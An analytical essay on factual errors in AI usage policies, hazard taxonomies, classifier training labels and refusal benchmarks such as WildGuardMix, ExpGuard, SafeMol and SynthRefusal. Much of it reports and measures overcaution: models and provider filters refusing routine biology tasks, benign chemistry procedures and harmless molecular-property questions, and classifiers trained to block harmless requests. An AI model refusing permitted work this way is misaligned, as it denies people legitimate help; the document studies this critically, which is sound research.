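Anthropic's section on weapons is harder to interpret. It prohibits producing "dangerous materials" but does not define them. The same sentence ends with a phrase about systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force", and a reader can't tell whether that phrase also limits the materials. If it does not, a manufacturer of oven cleaner might be breaking the rule. Anthropic also prohibits acquiring chemical weapons "or their precursors", meaning the ingredients used to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists triethanolamine, the hand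 cream ingredient, as a precursor but exempts peaceful uses. Anthropic's sentence has no such exemption, though the policy's introduction helps by stating that the prohibitions do not categorically rule out any industry.

An earlier Anthropic policy grouped weapons under "Illegal or Highly Regulated Weapons or Goods", which mixed legal status with danger. The current version lists controlled substances under illegal activity and gives weapons their own heading. This is an improvement because readers no longer have to infer how harmful something is from how heavily a government regulates it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that most of the latest changes clarify existing rules, and that the new examples draw on misuse from the past year, including in weapons development. Anthropic updates the policy annually, which may be enough for general prohibitions but may be too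 slow for factual claims. Facebook, for example, had to withdraw its claim about the virus in less than four months.

OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026) are an example of deliberate breadth. They apply to the products that merchants list in its shopping features, and do not restrict what its models may discuss. They exclude cannabis, prescription medicines and dietary supplements under a single heading. They also exclude pepper spray "given legal restrictions in many jurisdictions". Britain treats pepper spray as a prohibited weapon, while most American adults can buy it legally. OpenAI acknowledges that the law varies but chooses one rule anyway, a business decision that loses it some sales. For certain knives and crossbows, it follows local law instead. The breadth would become an error if somebody reused the list of excluded products as a list of hazards, and a model then treated a question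 about vitamin D like one about a controlled drug.

These documents contain no plain errors, but that is only mildly reassuring, because factual claims are more likely to appear in the detailed rules that companies write for labellers and classifiers, such as those Anthropic rewrote in August. Outsiders rarely see these rules in full, and complaints may not reveal the errors either. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly. If the policy itself rests on a false claim, a reviewer who checks only enforcement will find that staff followed the policy and reject the appeal.

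### Hazard taxonomies

Developers also sort dangers with taxonomies, which are sets of categories for testing models. MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks, publishes a widely used one. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an early version in which non-violent crimes included the sale, purchase or use of "illegal, highly regulated or unregistered items", a category that had "dangerous substances" as one of its subdivisions. Placing dangerous substances in a category based on legality leaves no obvious place for those that are legal, although the drafters were considering letting a test item belong to several categories.

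*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents the first full version, with 12 categories that range from indiscriminate weapons to defamation. It divides them into physical hazards, non-physical hazards and hazards that depend on context. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, explains in its summary that a model's answer in the last group may be acceptable in one setting but not in another. This grouping allows for circumstances that a simple list of forbidden topics ignores.

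A good grade on the MLCommons benchmark cannot show that its categories are accurate. MLCommons sends test prompts to a model, and a set of specially trained language models judges whether each answer violates a written standard. People check a small percentage of these judgements. The model then receives a grade from Poor to Excellent. If the standard contained a false statement about a chemical, a model that repeated the mistake would score better than one that got the chemistry right.

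Ghosh and colleagues also treat every country the same way, and acknowledge that future versions need to address regional requirements. Treating countries alike is reasonable for indiscriminate weapons, which almost every country prohibits. It works less well for non-violent crimes, because selling cannabis is a licensed business in Canada and a serious offence in Singapore.

### Exact lists and general principles

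The Facebook case supports both sides of an argument about how to write rules. Because the company had published an exact list, critics could point to one line and Facebook could delete only that line. Under a vague ban on harmful misinformation, moderators might have removed the same posts for years without anyone finding the mistake. Exact rules are also easier to apply consistently, and a chemist or lawyer can check them without access to the model.

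On the other hand, the exact list introduced the error. A general rule against health claims that could cause imminent injury would have given moderators little reason to remove speculation about a laboratory. Lists are also never complete, and somebody has to keep every line accurate. A principle such as "do not help people poison each other" needs no revision when a chemist discovers a new poison.

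OpenAI has moved some way towards principles in its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it intended the document to cover every reason a model should refuse a request. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimisation as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

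This shift is easy to exaggerate. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The absolute limits are unchanged, and the document still consists mainly of rules of action. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. If so, a model will get the least guidance on borderline questions, where factual accuracy matters most.

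A model that judges consequences for itself depends more on its knowledge of chemistry and law. Mowshowitz also noticed that the highest level of the Spec, which users and developers can't override, now puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws". This wording is correct in every country, unlike a worldwide rule that pepper spray is illegal. But when somebody asks where to buy pepper spray, the model has to work out whether that person is in London or Houston and apply the law there.

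The table below compares the two approaches for each form of error.

| Form of error | With exact rules | With general principles |
|---|---|---|
| Official list used as a stand-in for danger | The error recurs in every case until someone edits the rule | The model has to know how dangerous the substance is, and may have learned the same confusion from its training text |
| Category that joins unlike things | Drafters can split it into separate entries | The model has to separate the harmless members from the harmful ones |
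| Fact that has gone out of date | Staff can correct the line, if they notice | The model relies on training data that ends at a certain date, unless it looks the fact up |
| One country's law treated as universal | Drafters can name the country in each entry, which makes for a long list | The model has to know the user's location and the law there |

Writing a policy as general principles removes false statements from it, but the model still needs the facts, and errors in the model are harder to find. Anyone who can read a rule can spot a false line in it, while an error in the model appears only when somebody asks about the relevant subject. Errors in the model can also take longer to correct. Staff can fix a written rule in minutes if the model consults the rules each time it answers, but if it learned the error in training, they usually have to retrain it and then check whether the correction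 carries over to related questions.

Exact rules reduce this dependence on the model's knowledge only for the things they name.

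## Errors in the labels that train and test classifiers

A classifier learns the written rules only indirectly, through labelled examples, so wrong labels can undo a correct rule. AI companies rarely publish their labels, and most of the evidence about such errors comes from open datasets. Other researchers often reuse one of these, WildGuardMix, which has about 92,000 labelled examples covering 13 kinds of risk. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it to train and test a classifier of the same name. They made labels in all three common ways: paying people, using a model and copying from an older source.

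### Where labels come from

For the test part of WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Applicants had to know English, have a good record on the site, and reach at least 80% agreement with the researchers on a trial task. They did not need to know any chemistry, medicine or law. Three workers judged each of 1,725 pairs of request and answer, and the majority decided the label. The instructions listed several kinds of harm and told workers to mark anything else that was "harmful by common sense". Common sense works fairly well for threats and insults but poorly for triethanolamine, where the right label depends on a fact most people don't know.

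The workers' agreement on whether a request was harmful had a kappa of 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then ran GPT-4 on the same items and checked by hand the ones where it disagreed with the workers. This is a sensible way to catch slips, but it misses any mistake that the workers and GPT-4 both made.

People are too slow and expensive to label most training sets, so models do much of the labelling. Models also wrote most of the training requests in WildGuardMix, some of them harmful by design and others harmless but alarming. GPT-4 then labelled examples and moved those that did not match their intended label. When Rao and colleagues checked 500 items against human votes, GPT-4 agreed with the people on 92% of requests but on only 82% of answers. They took this as confirmation that the labels were good. However, people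 would still have chosen the other label for about one request in twelve, and the figures alone do not show who was right.

Later projects have several models vote on labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a dataset in which a label stood only if three models agreed on it, while people settled the disputed cases. In *DT-Guard* (2026), an expert instead checked the cases where the models voted unanimously to change an existing label, and the developers dropped any example whose correction the expert rejected.

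Voting, like layering filters, works best when errors are independent. If three labellers each err at random on 10% of items, the majority is wrong on only about 3%. But three people who all think a chemical weapons list is a list of poisons will vote unanimously for the wrong label, and so may three models that learned from the same web pages. *Triaging Threats* never sends a unanimous mistake to a person. *DT-Guard* does so only if the mistake contradicts the old label, so nobody reviews a mistake that the old label shares.

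Copying labels from another source is the cheapest way to label requests. Rao and colleagues took 9,491 human-written requests from older datasets, and labelled another 1,888 real user requests with OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that flags content such as hate and violence. They considered a further audit of these sources unnecessary. Yet in their own tests the same tool had an F1 score of only 12 out of 100 at recognising harmful requests. F1 combines the share of a tool's flags that are correct with the share of harmful items it finds. Most of the tool's "safe" labels were probably right because most real requests are harmless, but its low score makes it a questionable source of labels.

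A label can also become wrong when someone reuses it for a different purpose. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired answers, annotators marked the safer answer in each pair, which may still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a screening model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the preferred answer unsafe in 82% of 43,452 pairs. In another common dataset, HH-RLHF, a "rejected" answer may only have been less helpful, and the same model judged 87% of the rejected answers safe. Only 12% of the pairs from both datasets passed a filter that required a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. These percentages depend on the judgement of one small model, but a developer who read "preferred" as "safe" would clearly have trained a classifier on many wrong labels.

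WildGuardMix has also been relabelled. It includes more than 15,000 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model out of its safeguards. In one experiment, *Trust The Typical* (2026) counts every jailbreak-style request as harmful, whatever its original label. That may suit a method that looks for unusual requests, but it reverses the dataset creators' judgement of the harmless ones.

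Categories cause the same problem. BeaverTails, another dataset that developers often borrow from, has a single category for drug abuse, weapons and banned substances. Developers who copy it into a category called "dangerous materials" again confuse legal status with danger. *Triaging Threats* combined nine datasets and relabelled everything, because it found that mapping the old labels directly "introduces mismatch and noise". *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which covers AI benchmarks in general, criticises developers for freezing labels at release and then silently copying them into later benchmarks, "errors and all".

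### How a classifier learns a mistake

During training, a classifier estimates the probability p that each example is harmful. The training program calculates a penalty from this estimate and the example's label, then adjusts the classifier to reduce the penalty. The usual penalty is −ln(p) if the label is "harmful" and −ln(1 − p) if it is "safe".

Suppose a classifier sensibly gives the question about hand cream a 2% probability of being harmful. The penalty is about 0.02 if the question is labelled "safe", but about 3.9, nearly 200 times as large, if a labeller has wrongly marked it as harmful. A wrong label therefore distorts training most when the classifier is confidently right.

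Correct labels on similar examples can limit the effect of a wrong one. If a dataset contains ten nearly identical harmless questions about triethanolamine and k of them are labelled "harmful", the total training penalty is lowest when the classifier gives each question a k/10 probability of being harmful. With one careless label, the classifier settles near 10% and allows the question at any ordinary cut-off. If a labeller's false belief leads to eight wrong labels, the classifier settles near 80% and blocks the question. Because consistent errors don't cancel out as random ones partly do, a misunderstanding that affects 1% of labels can do more harm than typing errors that affect 5%. The classifier may also misjudge questions about substances that nobody labelled, if it learns to rely on a feature that the mislabelled examples share, such as a long chemical name.

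The choice of labels can affect how often a model refuses benign requests without making it any better at refusing harmful ones. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), models trained with labels from a judge refused 45.6% of benign requests, while models trained with what the study calls prompt-shared labels refused 40.5%. Both refused about 85% of toxic requests. The models that refused less also reached the length limit more often, so their extra answers were not necessarily useful.

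Whether to count an uncertain example as safe or harmful is a value judgement, so neither choice is a factual error. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes a dataset of 29,048 examples labelled by people, who could choose "Safe", "Unsafe" or "Needs Caution". Voting gave 3,840 examples (13%) the "Needs Caution" label, and the developers counted them all as safe for training. They had tried both options for an earlier pair of classifiers called Aegis-Guard. In Rao and colleagues' tests, the version that treated such cases as harmful scored 78.5 at recognising harmful requests in WildGuardMix, and the lenient version scored 71.5. The order reversed on a set of answers built around questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, where the strict version scored 52.8 and the lenient one 60.4.

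### Wrong labels in a test

Errors in a test set are in some ways worse than errors in training data, because they distort the score that would reveal a problem. In an invented example, a test contains 1,000 requests, of which 100 are truly harmful. The labellers mark 10 of these as safe and 18 of the 900 safe requests as harmful. The test then has 108 requests labelled "harmful" (90 correctly and 18 wrongly) and 892 labelled "safe" (882 correctly and 10 wrongly).

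A perfect classifier flags exactly the 100 harmful requests. Measured against the labels, it appears to miss 18 of the 108 requests labelled harmful (16.7%) and to raise false alarms on 10 of the other 892 (1.1%). The table compares it with two classifiers that have learned some or all of the labellers' mistakes but make no others.

| Classifier | Apparent misses | Apparent false alarms | Apparent F1 | True misses | True false alarms |
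|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 18 of 108 | 10 of 892 | 86.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| Repeats half of the label errors | 9 of 108 | 5 of 892 | 93.4 | 5 of 100 | 9 of 900 |
| Repeats all of the label errors | 0 of 108 | 0 of 892 | 100 | 10 of 100 | 18 of 900 |

The ranking places less accurate classifiers above more accurate ones, because a classifier scores higher when it repeats the labellers' mistakes. It can easily learn to do this if the same labellers produced its training data.

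The 18 apparent misses are also harmless requests that the perfect classifier was right to allow. A developer who saw a miss rate of 16.7% might lower the cut-off to reduce that rate, which would block harmless requests without stopping any more misuse. The distortion grows when harmful requests are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 requests are harmful and the labellers err at the same rates, they mark 1 harmful request as safe and about 20 safe ones as harmful. The perfect classifier then appears to miss about 20 of the 29 requests labelled harmful, or 69%. Labels that sort requests into more than two levels, such as the risk tiers in RefusalBench, can mislead in the same way.

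Developers find labeling errors when they read the cases their classifiers got "wrong". *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that a substantial share of apparent errors across five benchmarks came from labels that were ambiguous or arguably incorrect. Some requests labeled safe mentioned covert poisoning or asked about lethal methods. However, developers have an obvious interest in blaming the labels, and reviewing only these cases cannot reveal wrong labels that match the classifier's output.

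*CourtGuard* (2026) includes a case in which a dataset labelled a factually wrong medical answer "safe". A model, asked about treating diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, explained how to mix them and claimed that the result could help regulate blood sugar. A labeller looking for violence or abuse would see a friendly recipe, but a patient who relied on it instead of insulin could die.

Models can recheck labels far faster than people can. *Protect* (2025) describes a model that disagreed with about 21% of the labels in its developers' data, mostly by clearing items labelled as violations. The developers treated the changes as corrections. Some surely were, but a disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model or the labeller was right.

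Item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to study test questions, can help people find suspicious items. It estimates how hard each question is from who answers it correctly. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. In the audit of general benchmarks mentioned above, 81% of the items that the method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. The method works less well when a label reflects a popular misconception, because strong models may give the same wrong answer and be marked correct.

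### A second opinion on WildGuardMix

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) introduces AIMS, a dataset for teaching classifiers to work out what a user is trying to achieve. To build it, the researchers had six university students relabel part of WildGuardMix without seeing the original labels. The students divided the requests among themselves, with some overlap. For each request, they wrote one sentence about the user's goal and rated the request on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. The typical label took about a minute. After the researchers removed unusable items, 1,275 different requests remained.

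When the researchers reduced the four-point scale to two points, the new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of requests. Another 15.2% moved from safe to harmful, and 12.3% moved from harmful to safe. All three figures are shares of the whole set, although one sentence in the paper can give the impression that the 15.2% is a share of only the requests labeled safe in WildGuardMix.

The researchers chose requests that were hard to classify, so the 27.5% figure does not mean that 27.5% of all labels in WildGuardMix are wrong. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the data, ran them on the rest and kept requests whose average probability of harm fell between 35% and 65%. This removed the easy requests, which make up most ordinary traffic.

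The students also disagreed with one another. On the 225 requests that more than one of them labelled, their kappa was 0.55, the same as for Rao and colleagues' crowdworkers. If "safe" and "harmful" are about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that two students chose the same label roughly 78% of the time. The original labels matched the students' labels 72.5% of the time, which is not much lower. Much of the apparent error in WildGuardMix is therefore about as much disagreement as one would expect between two students.

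Some evidence suggests that the new labels are better on the whole. Ferrao and colleagues trained a classifier twice on the same requests, changing only the labels, and its average F1 on other tests rose from 0.800 with the old labels to 0.811 with the new ones. The gain is small, but random relabelling is unlikely to have produced one.

Few of these disagreements seem to concern facts about hazards. Of the requests written to disguise their purpose, 18.7% moved from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of plain requests, which suggests disagreement about what the user wanted. Other disagreements concern values. One student rated a request for an insult about a hairy back "completely harmful", and factual expertise could not show that rating to be false. The students had studied language technology, so both they and the original labellers could easily have misjudged a question that required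 knowledge of toxicology.

### ExpGuard and technical terms

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for dangers that only a specialist would recognise. Its opening example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is about misleading investors or lenders. A classifier that interprets "haircut" only in its everyday sense has no basis for flagging the request.

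To find technical terms, the researchers collected hundreds of thousands of page titles from Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories, removed the names of people, organisations and places, and had GPT-4o pick out terms that could appear in harmful requests. Three people then voted on the remaining terms, which left 2,646. GPT-4o wrote harmful requests around these terms, and the researchers derived harmless ones from Wikipedia articles.

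Three models from different companies (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max) next assigned every example to one of 13 categories of harm or labeled it harmless. The researchers kept an example only if at least two models gave it the same label. They also deleted examples whose majority label contradicted their intended purpose. This removes many errors but also informative cases. For example, if GPT-4o tried to write a harmful request but produced a harmless one that sounded sinister, the three models might label it harmless. The researchers would then delete it, so the classifier couldn't learn from it that such requests are fine.

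A majority vote can produce the wrong label when most of the voting models lack the relevant knowledge. One request in the paper asks how to perform Durkan's test, in which a clinician presses on a patient's wrist for up to 30 seconds to check for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two of the three models classed the request as harmful, on the ground that an untrained person might do the test badly or misread the result. Gemini classed it as harmless. Pressing on a wrist carries very little risk, so the majority was wrong unless one thinks that people should not learn about diagnostic tests.

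Each of the three models gave conflicting labels to another request, about profiting from brief delays between currency markets, and a step-by-step answer to it. Claude and Gemini labeled the request fraudulent but the answer harmless. Qwen labeled the request harmless but the answer harmful. By vote, the request was labeled harmful and the answer harmless.

#### Scores against WildGuard

The finished classifier, also called ExpGuard, did much better than WildGuard on a new test of 2,275 examples from the three fields. The API tools in the table are services that other programs call to check text.

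| Classifier | F1 on requests | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 0.3 | 0.6 |

ExpGuard had an advantage on this test because the same process produced the test and its specialist training data. When Choi and colleagues retrained it without that data, its score on requests fell to 85.3, almost level with WildGuard. The lost points may reflect real knowledge of finance and medicine, the habits of three particular models, or both. The second possibility matches the invented table above, where a classifier gains by repeating the labellers' mistakes. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. ExpGuard's lead on answers is harder to explain by such habits, because that score fell only to 92.0 after retraining. On older public tests, ExpGuard and WildGuard were nearly equal.

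Choi and colleagues present the scores near zero as evidence of "severe limitations" in widely used moderation tools, but much of the gap is more likely due to the tools being built for a different job. Perspective is designed to detect abusive comments, and OpenAI's tool is designed to detect categories such as hate and violence. A polite question about tax evasion contains none of these, so a tool that doesn't flag it is working as designed. A bank that relied on such a tool to catch financial crime would still have a serious problem.

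#### What the bankers checked

Experts reviewed only the 964 financial examples in the test. Three bank employees looked at each one, compared their decisions and accepted any label on which two of them agreed. Their labels closely matched the models' labels, with a kappa of 0.89 for requests and 0.98 for answers. Choi and colleagues write that this result also gives confidence in the medical and legal labels.

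That is a large step, because the bankers could see the models' label while they chose their own, and people tend to accept a plausible answer that is already on the screen. The bankers were also co-authors of the paper. A blind review might have found nearly the same agreement, but this review can't establish that.

Medical examples were harder for the models to classify. All three models chose the same category for 76% of the financial examples they labelled, 69% of the legal ones and 50% of the medical ones. An expert check was therefore least likely to find errors in the financial labels.

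The bankers' instructions don't transfer to medicine either. They were to mark a request unsafe if it sought illegal behaviour or a way around the law, and safe otherwise. Many medical dangers are perfectly legal. One of the paper's own examples asks about giving a patient an intravenous feeding solution by another route, and its label is "harmful" because this could cause infection or injury. Under the bankers' rule it would probably be safe.

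The same rule is hard to reconcile with an example from finance. In arbitrage betting, a gambler backs every outcome of an event with different bookmakers whose odds disagree. If one bookmaker pays £210 for a winning £100 bet on one tennis player, and another pays the same for a bet on the opponent, a gambler who makes both bets spends £200 and collects £210 whoever wins. The paper includes a request for a way to do this as an example labelled "harmful". According to the paper's explanation, the practice "isn't always illegal", but many betting platforms forbid it, and some methods, such as using bots, can break their terms of service.

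The request does not mention bots. A gambler who breaks a bookmaker's terms may lose the account, but that is a matter between the gambler and the bookmaker. One could defend the label as a value judgement that a model should not help customers break contracts. But the label does not follow from the bankers' rule, and it cannot rest on a belief that the practice is always illegal, because the explanation contradicts that. A classifier trained only on the label learns to treat the question like one about fraud, because its training data leaves out the explanation.

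### When the label is right and the lesson is wrong

Even accurate labels can teach a model something unintended. In *SafeMol*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) safety-trained Omni-Mol, a chemistry model that can read both text and molecular structures. They took their hazardous molecules from earlier studies and official lists, including those of the OPCW and the US agencies responsible for drugs, explosives and the environment. After processing, 618 molecules remained, all with the same "hazardous" label. This is another case of copying, and it has the usual drawback that anyone who copies the OPCW's schedules in full will give triethanolamine the same label as phosgene.

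The training set was otherwise carefully designed. Each hazardous molecule appeared in requests for a laboratory procedure, which the model should refuse, and in legitimate questions, which it should answer. The researchers added procedure requests about benign molecules, which the model should also answer. A model could not do well on this set by reacting to a molecule's name alone.

After the safety training, Omni-Mol answered most legitimate questions about hazardous molecules, refusing only 1% of them in the test. But it refused 19 of 122 procedure requests about benign molecules when given only text, and 13 of 122 when given the structures as well. Before the training, it had refused none of the 122. Wang and colleagues found that the refused molecules were only slightly more similar to hazardous ones than the answered molecules were, averaging 0.28 versus 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

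The most likely explanation is that the model partly learned to refuse requests for procedures in general. The training set contained 1,034 procedure requests to refuse and 984 to answer. Telling them apart requires knowledge of chemistry, but recognizing a request for a procedure does not. When the researchers phrased the requests in ways that had not appeared in training, refusals for benign molecules rose to 37 of 122 with text alone and 30 of 122 with structures. The same training made another chemistry model, ReactXT, refuse more than a third of the requests about benign molecules.

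More data of the same kind did not help. As the training set grew, the model refused fewer legitimate questions about hazardous molecules but more requests for procedures for benign ones. It helped a little to label separately whether the molecule is hazardous and whether the user wants a procedure. Wang and colleagues had added a small component to the model to predict each property. With these components, the model refused 19 of the benign requests instead of 21 with text alone, and 13 instead of 18 with structures.

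## What models know and get wrong about hazards

In the SafeMol experiments of Wang and colleagues, a chemistry model refused harmless procedures despite correct labels. A model's response also depends on what it learned about chemicals from its general training text and whether it applies that knowledge to the request.

Paracetamol can illustrate four ways a model misjudges hazards. The drug (called acetaminophen in the US) is safe for most people at the recommended dose, but an overdose can destroy the liver. A model may fail to recognise the thing named, for example if it has learned about paracetamol but not that Panadol is a brand of it. It may have learned something false, such as that any drug sold in a supermarket is safe at any dose. It may fail to apply facts it has learned, describing the danger correctly when asked but then approving a plan to take two cold remedies that both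 contain the drug. Or it may rely on a memorised list, warning about paracetamol because thousands of leaflets carry that warning, but not about a new painkiller that harms the liver in the same way.

To tell these failures apart, a tester has to ask the model what a substance is, how dangerous it is, and how to do some task in which the danger matters, then repeat the questions for a less familiar substance of the same kind. These failures also need different remedies. A reference database can supply a missing name or correct a wrong fact, but it does little for a model that has the fact and doesn't use it. Adding entries to a memorised list helps only with those entries.

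### Why a refusal is weak evidence of a belief

Many tests record only whether a request ended in a refusal, which may not have come from the model. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, published in July 2026 by the biology software company LatchBio, covers 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. In most of them, the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did. The filter blocked 40% of the routine biology tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model declined only 4%. In another part of the test, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 only to judge whether each task was acceptable. The filter still caused two-thirds of the refusals of routine tasks, and in those cases the model gave no judgment.

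Combinations that refused many routine tasks also tended to refuse many tasks with a concealed hazard (correlation 0.91). LatchBio concluded that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation cannot establish this, because a stricter filter will refuse more tasks of both kinds, whatever triggers it. Better evidence is that nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard.

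Models sometimes refuse questions that pose no apparent danger. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) asked 13 models 800 questions about basic properties of molecules, such as their weight or the number of rings they contain. Claude Fable 5 refused 38 of the questions at its lowest reasoning setting, 60 at the middle one and 75 at the highest, or roughly 5% to 9%. Most of these refusals concerned biologics, a group of mostly large drug molecules. When the researchers passed the refused questions to Claude Opus 5, the combined score at the highest setting rose from 87.5% to 96.4%, so Opus 5 must have answered nearly all of them correctly. Anthropic's deliberately broad biology filter is a more likely cause of the refusals than the model misclassifying the questions as dangerous.

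Refusals also distort tests of knowledge. A refused question usually counts as a wrong answer, so a low score for hazard knowledge may partly reflect caution. In the *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 lost two correct answers by refusing to state whether certain hazardous compounds have a smell. Opus 4.5 refused none of these questions, and five other families of models answered them correctly. People who design protective equipment need this information.

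### SynthRefusal and its index

The refusal test in onepot-Bench 0, called SynthRefusal, comes closer to separating the four failures. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, who work for a company that automates chemistry, asked 11 models how to make each of 282 substances: 50 benign substances, 50 substances prohibited in sport, 50 poisons, 32 explosives, 50 controlled drugs and 50 chemical warfare agents. They wrote the substances in four notations, because notation changes how often models refuse. They also tested 201 designer drugs, most of them close chemical relatives of controlled drugs.

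The responses fell into five groups: clean refusals, answers, partial disclosures (which reveal some of the chemistry before refusing), failures to identify the target, and answers about the wrong molecule. The last two are failures of recognition, and few refusal tests record them separately. The refusal rate covers only clean refusals and answers, so a model that failed to recognise 30 of 50 poisons, refused 18 and answered 2 would have a refusal rate of 90%, even though it had recognised only 20.

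A refusal rate also cannot rank models, since refusing everything would earn the top score. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko therefore combine two rates in an index:

A = √(c × q)

Here c is the share of benign requests that the model answers, and q is its average refusal rate across the categories it is supposed to refuse. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused about 95% of benign targets and almost all the others, so its index is about √(0.05 × 1), or 22%. The published figure is about 23%, and rounding explains the difference. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered nearly everything and scored close to zero. An ordinary average of c and q would have given each model about 50%, which is far too kind to both. (Youden's J, a related measure, adds the two rates and subtracts 1.)

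The index treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A model that answers 90% of benign requests and refuses 60% of harmful ones scores 73%, as does a model that answers 60% of benign requests and refuses 90% of harmful ones. A developer who considers answering a harmful request 10,000 times as bad as refusing a benign one would not consider the two models equally good.

### What the index counts as a target to refuse

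The researchers recorded where each molecule came from and, for controlled ones, which authority lists it, so others can check the labels. The categories mix sporting rules, law and danger. The sport category draws on the World Anti-Doping Agency's list, which exists largely to keep competition fair. An athlete can lose a medal for taking a prescribed drug that is legal to possess.

The designer drugs come from a Wikipedia list and fall into 11 classes. Three classes consist of enhancement compounds that are not scheduled as controlled drugs, including the class of erectile dysfunction drugs that contains Viagra. A company may still prefer that its model not explain how to make them at home, but the law does not determine this, so the preference is a precaution or a value judgement.

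These choices lower the score of a model that distinguishes the categories. Suppose a model answers every benign request and every question about the sport category, but refuses all questions about poisons, explosives, controlled drugs and warfare agents. It scores √(4/5), or 89%, on the first set. If it also refuses questions about the eight classes of designer drug that mostly resemble controlled drugs and answers those about the three unscheduled classes, it scores √(8/11), or 85%, on the second.

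The published refusal rates are detailed enough to recalculate the first score without the sport category. The table shows the recalculated scores for four models, averaged across all four notations at the highest reasoning setting. The official index uses one notation and averages across the reasoning settings, so its figures differ.

| Model | Index with the sport category | Index without it |
|---|---|---|
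| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75% | 78% |

The ranking stays the same, but Fable 5 falls from 4 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol to 9. Fable 5 refused 73% of the sport targets and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 15%, so the sport label had been helping Fable 5.

### Evidence of a memorised list

GPT-5.5 had the highest official index on the established targets, at about 85%, but scored only about 67% on the designer drugs. Fable 5 went from 84% to 80%. Both of GPT-5.5's scores use the same benign requests, so its drop must come entirely from fewer refusals. The ratio of its refusal rates is the square of the ratio of its scores, (67/85)² ≈ 0.62, so it refused designer drugs only about 62% as often as established targets. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko suggest that its high score may come more from recognising known molecules than from assessing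 risk.

The doubtful labels explain only part of this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5's average refusal rate was 56% across the 11 classes of designer drug, and 69% without the three unscheduled classes. The closest comparison in the first set is controlled drugs, with a refusal rate of 97%. Dropping the unscheduled classes removes about a third of the gap between designer and controlled drugs, though the controlled-drug rate is an average over four notations and the designer drugs appeared in only one.

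Memorisation is a plausible explanation for the rest, but the other failures could produce a similar result. GPT-5.5's refusal rate for designer drugs rose by about 17 percentage points between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by about 7 points. Extra reasoning should make little difference to a model that only checks a memorised list, so GPT-5.5 probably had some relevant knowledge that it did not use at the lowest setting. It may also have recognised some of the drugs and judged them legal, sometimes correctly, because laws vary by country and often do not yet cover new drugs. SynthRefusal cannot distinguish between these explanations because its questions cover how to make each substance, but not what the substance does or whether it is legal.

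### Hazard knowledge compared with refusal

Early tests of hazard knowledge gave poor results. In *ChemSafetyBench*, Han, Tang and colleagues (2024) asked models yes-or-no questions about the dangers of controlled chemicals and whether particular uses were safe. Even GPT-4o did little better than guessing. Vicuna, a small open model, had a surprisingly good F1 score, which the researchers attributed to bias in its guesses. If the right answer is "yes" 60% of the time, a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 75% without knowing any chemistry. GPT-4o did better once it could search the web and reason in steps, so it probably lacked some of the facts.

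Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models on what they know about chemical hazards and how often they refuse harmful requests. The models scored between 30% and 48% on the 675 toxicity and safety questions from ChemBench, a large chemistry test. The refusal test used 454 harmful chemistry requests. The table shows results for four of the models.

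| Model | Toxicity and safety questions answered correctly | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 10.4% |
| o4-mini | 47.6% | 45.4% |

The two small models at the top had similarly little knowledge of hazards, but one refused almost every request and the other refused almost none. All the requests were harmful, so a model could have received a perfect score by refusing indiscriminately.

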